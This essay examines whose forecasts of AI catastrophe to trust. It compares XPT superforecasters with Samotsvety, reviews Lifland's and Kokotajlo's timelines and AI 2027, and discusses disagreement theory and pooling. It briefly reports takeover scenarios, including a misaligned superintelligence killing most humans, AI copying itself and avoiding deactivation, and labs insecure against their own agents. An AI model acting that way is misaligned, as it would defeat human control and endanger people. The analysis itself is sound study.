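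The study's closest question to extinction was about nuclear war. In 1997 the specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance that someone would use one in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody did, and across the 10- and 25-year questions the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Despite the gap in scores, 25 years without nuclear use favours the 11% forecast over the 18% one by only 0.89/0.82, or less than 1.1 to 1.

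Tetlock and colleagues also worked out the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war before 2007. The specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, reversing the ranking. The researchers point out that this follows from logic alone, since if the best forecasters are the ones who worry least, a surprise catastrophe will give them the worst scores. For the longest periods the record didn't help in any case, because both groups put the probability of nuclear war within a century at about 40%.

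### Are these probabilities any use for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base any policy on estimates of extinction from AI. As they see it, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Asteroid forecasts can use a bit of both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Nothing similar exists for AI, so forecasters are left with personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a good record doesn't make that judgment credible, just as we wouldn't believe someone with a fine record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

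Their case is political as well as statistical. They argue that a government must give people reasons they can examine when it restricts their freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that putting probabilities on rare events is still useful for policy, because stated probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress and can be combined with scenario planning and other methods. Hickman worked for Metaculus, belongs to Samotsvety and helped write the main XPT paper, so this defence comes from inside the field. It is a good defence of forecasting AI progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor already agree that someone who has predicted AI milestones well deserves some trust about the next ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and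 Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, and calls the step from there to long-range questions an open problem.

A reader of the essay raised a harder objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they can be so sure. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but in practice treats an unknown risk much like a small one. They favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

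The essay argued that anyone who did trust these numbers should prefer the forecasters' to the AI experts', since domain experts tend to forecast worse. A year later, the XPT's resolved questions weakened that argument by showing that the two groups had forecast equally well overall and that the experts had done better on AI.

Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if the probabilities were accurate. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it and might well succeed. A forecast that took this into account would give a low probability of impact, but that would not be a reason to stop building the means to deflect asteroids. Forecasts of extinction from AI also depend on what people do about the danger, and some XPT teams gave low estimates partly because they expected regulation to work. If those estimates were used to justify not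 regulating AI, one of the reasons they were low would no longer hold.

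## Following top forecasters into full-time AI work

Years of work on AI might be a better reason to trust someone's risk estimate than a forecasting record on short-run questions. Several highly ranked forecasters have moved into full-time AI work since earning their records. Their cases are informative only if we know what they believed before and after the move. They have published many time-stamped forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but few of how likely it is to end in disaster.

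### From INFER to *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland's ranking clearly came before his full-time work on AI. He helped Samotsvety win the 2020 and 2021 seasons and later took first place on INFER's all-time leaderboard. Scores there accumulate, so first place reflects persistence as well as accuracy.

Eli Lifland learned the field partly by reviewing other people's work, including MacAskill's book and Carlsmith's report. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in August 2026, he recommends the same approach to newcomers. In 2022 he put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 35%, ten percentage points above his team's pooled figure.

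In early 2024 Lifland began drafting a scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who wrote the 2019 review of the Good Judgment Project's evidence. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario in April 2025 as *AI 2027*. In the story, AI systems automate coding and then AI research during 2027, and the leading company ends up with a superintelligence that doesn't share its makers' goals. In one ending, the US and China keep racing and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe. A sequel from July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the two countries could agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

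Lifland gave his 35% estimate well over a year before he started working on the scenario, so that job can't be the reason for it. But the estimate doesn't show what he believed in 2020, before he had won anything.

### Lifland's latest view of the risk

Lifland gave no overall probability of takeover in the interview. When Filan, the host, asked whether misaligned AI would kill all humans, Lifland said the chance was less than 50%. Many of his co-authors had put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

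His main reason was that AI systems in firm control would lose little by sparing people. They could, say, move everyone to Antarctica and accept slightly slower industrial growth, so even a tiny amount of concern for humans might be enough to save them. He also thought the AI systems might spare people as part of an implicit bargain with distant aliens who care about humans. But they might instead see people as a nuisance or a small threat, and perhaps kill them but keep scans of their brains.

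Combining this with Lifland's 35% from 2022 gives less than 17.5% for extinction through AI takeover. This is only a rough upper limit because the two numbers are about four years apart. That limit is 46 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, but Lifland's actual figure could be much lower. Lists of well-known people's estimates also put him at 35% to 40%, but they give no date and may repeat what he said in 2022.

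The chance of takeover depends heavily on whether companies can align their AI, meaning give it the goals they intend. Lifland said he was "generally confused" about this. The team had made the AI in the story misaligned mainly because that was its members' median view when they started. They listed goals an AI might acquire and picked one. Lifland recalled thinking it had a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

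The team also tried to write a happier ending in which the world slowed down long enough to be confident of success, but they couldn't find believable political conditions for such a long delay. In the ending they published, the company has only a few months to fix the problem and gets lucky.

Lifland has since built a very simple model of the odds, which assumes that success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how well its leaders make decisions. He doubts that a more elaborate version would help much, because the hard part is knowing how likely a given training process is to produce the wrong goals. After more than two years of work on AI scenarios, he therefore has detailed, regularly updated forecasts of timing but no comparable forecasts of danger.

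### Timelines that moved in both directions

The table tracks the two forecasters' medians. The project defines "AGI" as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It counts coding as fully automated once a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
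| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | about 2031 |
| Early 2026 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Fully automated coding | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Fully automated coding | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Fully automated coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Both moved their dates back when the project released a new model in December 2025, only partly in response to news about AI. Lifland told AXRP that much of the change came from correcting a mistake. In the old model, if AI made researchers twice as fast, software improved twice as fast. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the real gain is smaller.

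AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, brought the dates forward again. The project relies on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a skilled human would need. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 for both. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the task length required for full automation from three years to one.

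The interview came out in August, but the medians Lifland gave in it match his forecasts from before April. Quoting them as his August 2026 timelines would put automated coding about two years too late.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest version needs only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made engineers 2 times as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

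log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months,

and so points to May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same sum gives about 15 months, or November 2027. Kokotajlo had chosen five months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly. The forecasts of the two main authors are therefore not independent.

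Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating speed-ups, task lengths and company revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because he chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

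They also clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some had already been assuming this, but others may not have, so part of the shift in the table's dates could reflect a change in the question.

### The November surprise

Less than three months later, the team brought its forecasts forward sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

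In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, a forecast of 4% would have a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. This is only one question, but it shows that people who are very worried about AI can still underestimate how fast it is progressing.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than automated coding, which Lifland had expected in 2030 as recently as August. He was very uncertain, giving a 10% chance of automated coding by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. The authors also give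 a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Other observers accept that AI progress is speeding up but doubt that this supports the forecast dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and worries that some people are overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Progress from there to AI that beats experts in every field might depend on gathering data outside AI laboratories, and METR's findings don't cover how long that would take. This objection seems right, though it leaves the forecast for AI research largely intact. The findings give people who already doubted the next step no new reason to change their minds.

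These dates don't translate directly into a risk estimate. Lifland already expected AGI in the 2030s, so he must have thought it very likely by 2100. An earlier date raises his probability of takeover this century only if faster progress makes takeover more likely. The November update argues that it does, because companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and would use it to build its own successors. But only a new estimate from Lifland would show how much this changes his probability.

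### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to check, which gives the team something close to an AI-specific forecasting record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that real progress was moving at about 65% of the speed in the story. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

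| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The forecast of the coding score was the most clearly wrong. The best AI systems started at 72%, so they made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Other forecasters did no better on the same test. Respondents to a separate survey expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

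The grade for the forecast of coding task lengths depends on which prediction is used. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind *AI 2027*. But the published graph contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. A strict grader would use the second figure, because that graph is what readers saw.

Some later predictions failed for other reasons. In the story, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. The leading company in the story is also well protected against criminal hackers and insiders, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is that well protected, since neither is secure against its own AI agents. On the other hand, the authors predicted that Chinese AI would be about six months behind, and one analysis now puts the gap at four months.

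This record differs from a tournament score in several ways. The authors chose and combined the measures and graded their own predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%, though they thought this was a worse method. The story also gave a single path without probabilities, so it has no Brier score and nobody can compare it directly with the XPT's forecasts. Its pace was also faster than the authors expected. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives 2027 as their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later, so a pace of 65% overstates how wrong they were.

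In February and August the authors judged that AI was contributing much less to AI research than the story predicted. In November they concluded from METR's work that AI's acceleration of this research was five months ahead of the story. Progress in those three months may have been fast, but such a large change also suggests that nobody can yet measure this acceleration well.

Even so, the direction of the errors is a reason to give the story's writers more weight on the speed of AI progress than generalist forecasters with better tournament records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts less. The story overestimated progress in 2025, by a fairly modest amount.

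### Kokotajlo's record outside tournaments

Kokotajlo's reputation rests on published predictions rather than a tournament ranking. The best known is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account he wrote in 2021. Nardo (2026) goes through it claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

Kokotajlo's technical predictions mostly held up. He expected chatbots to start writing notes to themselves as they reasoned and then to become agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5×10²⁵ calculations, and AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to recover the cost of training runs above $100 million. His political and cultural predictions mostly failed. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda, AI that was good at changing people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological worlds.

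Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is impressive, but harder to interpret than a tournament result. Tournament organisers count everyone who enters, but nobody knows how many people published a detailed forecast of AI in 2021 and got it wrong, and Kokotajlo attracts attention partly because he was right. *AI 2027* is better evidence in this respect, since millions of people had read it before anyone could check its predictions.

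In July 2026 he said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that loss of control was more likely than not if companies and countries kept racing. He saw roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under the plan his team recommends. His team gives that plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If every other path carried a 50% risk, the overall risk would be between 43% and 48%. This is only a rough guide because it treats loss of control and total catastrophe as the same outcome.

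His record supports his timelines better than it supports these numbers. Takeover depends on how hard alignment is, which predictions about capability don't test, and on whether governments intervene, which is the kind of question he forecast badly. *AI 2027* made the same kind of error about China. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that the methods behind the successful technical forecasts will be of little use for predicting politics.

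### Expertise, prior concern or incentives?

Expertise and prior concern could explain these forecasters' high estimates, as they could for Samotsvety as a whole. A job in the field adds another possibility, which is pressure from colleagues, funders and their own public campaigns to stay worried. These explanations predict different histories:

| Explanation | Estimate before the ranking | Estimate just before the AI job | Estimate after years in the job |
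| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise raised it | Low | Low | High |
| Prior concern led to the job | High | High | High |
| The job's incentives raised it | Low | Low | High, but lower after leaving |

Lifland's 35% belongs in the middle column, which counts against the idea that his current job made him worried. He had already studied the main arguments by then, so the number could reflect either what he had learned from them or what he already believed. An estimate from 2020 would help separate the two, and a current answer to the 2022 question would show how full-time work has affected his estimate since.

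Kokotajlo's history is less useful for this purpose because his forecasts and his work on AI developed together, and he has no earlier ranking to use as a starting point.

Expertise and incentives are the hardest explanations to tell apart, since both predict that a forecaster's risk estimates will rise after taking the job. One way to distinguish them is to look at mistakes. If incentives were distorting the AI Futures Project's forecasts, its errors should mostly make AI look closer than it is. *AI 2027* did predict faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and the model published with it contained a mistake that made its dates earlier. But Lifland distrusted that model at the time, and forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 rather than the model's December 2028 to allow for problems he hadn't thought of. The team then publicly corrected the mistake and moved its dates later. Its biggest recent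 error, in August 2026, was to expect too little acceleration. This mixed record is some evidence against a strong bias in the timelines.

The incentives may be growing, however. In 2025 *AI 2027* described itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and said it aimed only for accuracy. The AI Futures Project has since published two sets of policy proposals, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. The November update combined new forecasts with a call for an industry-wide pause. Its authors released it quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. People who have publicly asked for a pause would find it awkward to announce later dates or a lower risk. The authors did announce later dates in December 2025, but that was before the campaign for Plan A.

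A strong incentive also does not always ruin a forecast. Company leaders have obvious reasons to exaggerate what AI will soon do, yet Todd found that they had been only a little too optimistic. Forecasts about next year's AI can soon be checked, which probably discourages exaggeration. Incentives could have more effect on estimates of takeover by 2100, which cannot be checked so soon.

Other members of Samotsvety have made similar moves. Nuño Sempere now works at Sentinel, a group that watches for emerging global catastrophes. Molly Hickman went to the Forecasting Research Institute, a move that didn't involve campaigning about AI. Sempere, Lifland and Tolga Bilge answered both of Samotsvety's surveys on AI risk, but the team didn't attach names to the answers, so they don't show how each person's estimates changed.

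Eight weeks of study barely changed the sceptics' estimates in the 2023 project, but several years might do more. A better test would be to ask a group of highly ranked forecasters, including some who never take a job in AI, the same takeover question every year. If those who study AI closely without joining the field become as worried as those who join, expertise is the likelier cause. If only those who join become more worried, incentives or colleagues' influence would be a better explanation.

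## Choosing whom to defer to when skilled groups disagree

Without repeated surveys of that kind, a reader who can't judge the arguments about AI has to decide whose estimate to use. The main options are to follow the group with the best forecasting record, follow the people who have studied AI risk the most, pool the groups' estimates, or defer to nobody.

### Five kinds of evidence about rival experts

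The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence, each of which a reader can look for here.

| Evidence | Samotsvety | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their arguments | One member's reasoning from 2022, short comments from 2024 | Written rationales from the XPT and the reviews of Carlsmith's report |
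| Agreement from other experts | AI safety leaders gave a similar median in 2026 | Later groups of superforecasters also gave low estimates |
| Credentials and ratings | Eight of sixteen members hold the superforecaster certificate | All hold it |
| Interests and biases | About half came from effective altruism, and some now work on AI | They may be in the habit of expecting little change |
| Track records | Two wins on INFER | Top scores on short-run questions, but poor forecasts of AI progress |

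A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes learn from how a debate goes. If one side answers every objection and the other never does, the first side probably knows more. He warns against judging by polish, because skilled debaters can sound better informed than they are. The debates about AI risk haven't produced such a winner. In the 2023 project that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, each camp could list the other's best arguments fairly well.

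Goldman illustrates bias with a study of reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions 5% of the time, compared with 38% for reports sponsored by nonprofits. A layperson can often find out who paid for a study. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot, because every expert the layperson might consult in that field has it too. Agreement from AI safety leaders is therefore weak support for Samotsvety's estimate, and agreement between two groups of superforecasters is weak support for theirs.

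### Following the best record

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because people can check them without knowing the subject. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly must know something that other people don't.

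Forecasts of AI takeover can't be checked in time to help anyone choose whom to defer to. Past forecasting records don't settle the choice either. Samotsvety and the superforecasters both did very well on ordinary questions, no shared set of questions shows which group is better, and some people belong to both. On AI progress, the XPT's specialists did better than its superforecasters, which is a reason to look beyond general forecasting records.

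### Following the people who know most about AI

When Samotsvety published its 2022 estimates, Lifland added a ranking of whose AI risk forecasts he gave the most weight:

1. individuals with great judgment who had spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra
2. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts
3. pooled forecasts from superforecasters
4. individual AI specialists with great judgment who hadn't spent much time forecasting AI risk

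He gave little weight to anything else. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. He thought most respondents to surveys of AI experts had incoherent views, because they didn't see it as their job to forecast what very powerful AI would do. He was least sure where to rank the AI specialists, whom he could have placed anywhere from second to fourth.

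Lifland admitted that he was biased about how his own team compared with superforecasters, but said he was "pretty confident based on personal experience", which outsiders can't check. In the discussion that followed, one superforecaster partly agreed with him, saying that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could and have no incentive to study every question in depth.

A reader who applied Lifland's ranking literally would probably start from a lower number than the 25% given by his team, Samotsvety. Carlsmith is in the top category, and his estimate at the time was "above 10%" for existential catastrophe by 2070, though the earlier deadline may explain some of the difference.

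The best argument for deferring to people who know AI well is that the XPT specialists had a better record of forecasting AI progress. The strongest objection is that people often study AI risk because they already worry about it. Knowledge of AI also isn't enough to decide whom to defer to, since Carlsmith and Sanders both know the subject and their forecasts support different conclusions.

Lifland ranks Samotsvety above the superforecasters, but not everyone would. After the XPT's results came out, someone asked online why its estimates of AI risk were so much lower than Samotsvety's, and another person replied with reasons to favour each side. The tournament had more forecasters and rewarded them through reciprocal scoring, and those who best predicted other people's answers gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. In Samotsvety's favour, the person who replied guessed that its members had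 spent longer thinking about the question and had more technical expertise.

These reasons are weaker than they look:

- **Sample size.** Eighty-eight superforecasters answered the XPT's AI risk questions and eleven people answered Samotsvety's, but extra forecasters help only if they don't all make the same mistake.
- **Reciprocal scoring.** In a group with a low median, the people who predict it best will usually have low estimates anyway.
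- **Time.** XPT participants had to spread their hours over 59 questions, while Samotsvety's meetings covered a single report about AI risk. The team may well have spent more time on this question, though nobody has published a comparison.
- **Technical knowledge.** Nearly half of Samotsvety's forecasters had some expertise in AI, but so did nearly half of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and as a group those reviewers still gave low estimates.

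None of this gives a strong reason to follow one group and ignore the other.

### Are the two groups peers?

Philosophers call people who are equally good at answering a question epistemic peers. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines the term more precisely. You count someone as your peer on a question if you think that, if the two of you disagreed about it, you would be equally likely to be mistaken. Elga argues that when you disagree with a peer, you should think they are as likely to be right as you are. He calls this the equal weight view.

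His main argument uses two friends who judge a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, then after enough disagreements that friend could be almost certain of having the better record without ever having checked a result, which is absurd. Similarly, an outsider who sides with the forecasting group Samotsvety whenever it disagrees with the superforecasters, and counts each case as another mistake by the superforecasters, hasn't learned anything about which group is better.

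Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes two meteorologists with the same training and data, and equally good Brier scores. One gives rain a 55% chance and the other 45%. Christensen thinks each should move towards the other, because neither has any reason, apart from the disagreement itself, to think the other made the mistake. He requires people to explain a disagreement without relying on the disputed reasoning. By this standard, a reader can't dismiss Samotsvety on the grounds that 25% is alarmist, or the superforecasters on the grounds that 2% is complacent.

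Christensen allows an exception for answers that fail an independent check. If a friend splitting a restaurant bill says each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the friend has clearly made a mistake. A forecast of exactly 0% for extinction might fail a similar check, because nobody can be certain that it won't happen, but estimates of 2% and 25% both pass.

The two groups look roughly like peers on ordinary questions, but it is harder to say whether they are peers on AI risk. Elga explains why such disputes are difficult with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann already thinks Beth is usually wrong on related questions and doesn't count her as a peer on this one. If Ann set aside those related beliefs, she would have too little left to judge Beth by.

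The dispute about AI looks similar. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger described four possible explanations for the disagreement between the sceptical and concerned forecasters, and said he had found significant evidence for two: different long-run expectations and different worldviews that go beyond AI. For example, people in the XPT who saw more risk from one source tended to see more from others, perhaps because they thought the world was more fragile. The forecasters may therefore have no neutral way to decide whether the other side are their peers.

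A reader with firm views about how fragile the world is could follow Ann's example and trust whichever group shares them. Elga accepts that in practice his view often means deferring most to people who agree with you on related matters. That may be consistent, but it doesn't help a reader who starts without a view. It seems reasonable for that reader to treat the two groups as approximate peers.

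### When the arguments should count too

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the equal weight view. Under that view, if two peers study the same evidence and one arrives at 70% and the other at 30%, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly objects that this lets the two opinions swamp the evidence they were based on. He proposes the total evidence view, under which the right answer depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions of it, so a peer who judged the evidence well may not have to move all the way to 50%.

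Kelly still thinks other people's opinions count. He imagines a mathematician who correctly proves a famous conjecture and then shows the proof to several colleagues, one at a time. Each independently says it is flawed. Even though the colleagues are wrong, the mathematician should become less confident.

A reader who knows only the forecasters' numbers should do the same thing on either view, because Kelly agrees that someone who has only the opinions of a group of peers to go on should give each opinion equal weight. The dispute matters more for readers who have studied the arguments about AI and can judge them reasonably well. On Kelly's view, they may lean towards the group with the better arguments. On Elga's and Christensen's, they need a reason apart from those arguments to think that the other group made the mistake.

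The equal weight view is also a philosophical position, not a neutral default, and Weatherson points out that philosophers who seem to be peers disagree about it. Anyone who applied the view to that disagreement would have to become less sure of the view itself.

### How many independent voices does a group contain?

Goldman warns against simply counting the experts on each side. A guru's thousand devoted followers add no evidence for what the guru believes, because they would believe it whether or not it was true.

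He makes the point with probabilities. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false, so that the expert's belief favours the claim by 2 to 1. If a colleague agrees with the expert 90% of the time, whether or not the expert is right, the colleague's agreement adds nothing and the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If the colleague agrees 90% of the time when the expert is right but only 60% of the time when the expert is wrong, the ratio rises to

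2 × 0.9/0.6 = 3 to 1.

Forecasters can discuss a question and still be partly independent if they would have noticed some of each other's mistakes. Samotsvety's members clearly weren't repeating one leader's opinion, since their answers on takeover varied widely. But if Carlsmith's report left out something important, they could all have missed it. The XPT's superforecasters made their first forecasts alone, which helps, but they later worked in teams and may share habits that tournaments reward.

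Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail when people use good judgment in choosing whom to follow. If a hundred careful people independently decided to trust the same expert, that would be some evidence that the expert was worth trusting. But this doesn't justify simply counting the forecasters on each side, because Samotsvety's members and the XPT's superforecasters didn't reach their estimates by independently deciding to trust the same expert.

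A standard formula from statistics shows how much dependence matters. If the errors of any two people in a group of *n* have a correlation of *r*, the group's average is worth about as much as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. Take the XPT's 88 superforecasters and the five Samotsvety members who weren't highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. With no correlation, they count as 88 and five voices, and the five deserve about 5% of the total weight. With a correlation of only 0.1 in each group, they count as about 9.1 and 3.6 voices, and the five deserve 28%. With a correlation of 1, each group is a single voice and they deserve half.

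If two groups differ in size but their members are equally skilled, giving the groups equal weight therefore treats each one as a single person. The right weights lie between that and weighting by headcount. Nobody has measured the correlation within each group, so we have to use a range of weights.

### Pooling the estimates

The XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe is the closest of the XPT's published figures for 2100 to Samotsvety's takeover estimate. The 14% from the five less engaged members makes some allowance for selection, so 14% and 2.13% are the best pair to start with. Their odds are 0.163 and 0.0218, and the geometric mean of those odds is 0.0595, or a probability of 5.6%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 8.1%.

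People more often quote the headline figures, 25% for takeover and 0.38% for extinction. With equal weights, these pool to 3.4% using the geometric mean of odds and 12.7% using the arithmetic mean. The table also shows the results for other weights.

| Weight on Samotsvety | 14% and 2.13%, geometric | 14% and 2.13%, arithmetic | 25% and 0.38%, geometric | 25% and 0.38%, arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
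| 25% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| 75% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 9.8% | 18.8% |

For the better-matched pair, the highest result is about three times the lowest. For the headline pair, it is about 16 times the lowest, so someone could probably get the answer they wanted by choosing the method and weights.

Switching from the better-matched pair to the headline pair lowers the equally weighted geometric mean from 5.6% to 3.4% but raises the equally weighted arithmetic mean from 8.1% to 12.7%, because a very low forecast pulls the geometric mean down much further.

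A more basic problem with pooling 25% and 0.38% is that the first is a probability of takeover and the second is a probability of extinction, so their average isn't the probability of anything. Replacing 0.38% with the 2.13% for catastrophe, and keeping Samotsvety's 25%, raises the geometric result from 3.4% to 7.8%. Replacing 25% with 14% to allow for selection then lowers it to 5.6%. The choice of outcome therefore changes this result more than the allowance for selection does.

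Even the 14% and 2.13% estimates refer to different outcomes, but estimates of existential catastrophe following AGI by 2070 allow a rough check of how much this matters. Good Judgment's superforecasters implied about 2.4% and Samotsvety about 20%. Pooling them gives between 7% and 11%, depending on the method. Using only Samotsvety's five less engaged members lowers its figure to about 12% and the pooled estimate to between 5% and 7%. That range is close to the 5.6% to 8.1% from the first pair, so the difference in outcomes probably doesn't distort the result much.

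The arithmetic mean seems the better way to combine the two groups' forecasts, because the groups probably differ more in how they picture the future than in what they know. The same reasoning applies to the disagreement inside Samotsvety.

The main argument against pooling is that the pooled estimate of 8% may not match any picture of how AI will turn out. If the superforecasters are right, it is nearly four times too high, and if Samotsvety's less engaged members are right, it is a little over half the true figure. A pooled estimate is a reasonable basis for a decision under uncertainty, but it doesn't explain why the risk would be 8%.

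### Declining to defer

Some philosophers would advise a reader not to choose at all. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues against trying to solve Goldman's problem, partly because the attempt won't reliably give a layperson a better justified judgment. Christensen adds that disagreement is common where evidence is meager or where people are bad at responding to it. If skilled people still disagree this much after months of argument, perhaps nobody is yet in a good position to estimate the risk.

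This is a good reason to treat any estimate as tentative, but a weaker reason to do without one, because people who refuse to give a number still have to act. A government that ignores the risk is treating it as small, and one that restricts AI development because of the risk is treating it as fairly large. Karger similarly told 80,000 Hours that people in policy debates already assume the risk is big enough to matter but seldom state the probability they are starting from. He thinks published estimates are useful for making that probability explicit, even though the experts and the superforecasters "might both be wrong".

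Waiting for better evidence may not help much either. In the 2023 project, the two camps began about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected the most informative short-term question to narrow that gap by only about one point by 2030. An unexpected event could do more. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that independent testers would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, but said such a finding would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

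Declining to defer makes most sense for readers who have no decision to make, or whose decision would be the same at any plausible level of risk.

### A procedure

1. **Match the outcomes.** Write down what each group forecast, by what date and under what conditions. Replace any figure that doesn't fit, or convert it and state the assumption. Don't average takeover with extinction.

2. **Check the records.** Find out who made each estimate and what they have forecast well. Records on ordinary questions can show that two groups both deserve a hearing, and records on AI progress can help with timelines. Neither kind shows much about how dangerous AI would be.

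3. **Discount for dependence and selection.** Ask whether a group's members would have caught each other's mistakes, and give extra members less weight if they probably wouldn't have. Use estimates from members who weren't already part of a worried community if there are any. Look for selection among the sceptics too.

4. **Pool.** Choose weights before calculating the result. Elga suggests a way to think about them: ask how likely each group would be to be right if the two disagreed, leaving aside your own reasoning about the question. (He doesn't offer this as a formula for averaging probabilities.) Without a strong reason to prefer either group, start with equal weights and use the arithmetic mean.

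5. **Report a range.** Vary the weights and try the other method. For 14% and 2.13%, this gives roughly 3% to 11%, with 8% as a central figure. The true uncertainty is wider, since the range covers only the choice of weights and method. Lifland himself wrote in 2022 that more reflection could move his 35% to anywhere between 10% and 90%. Give the forecasters' reasons along with the range, because, as Karger told 80,000 Hours, policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number".

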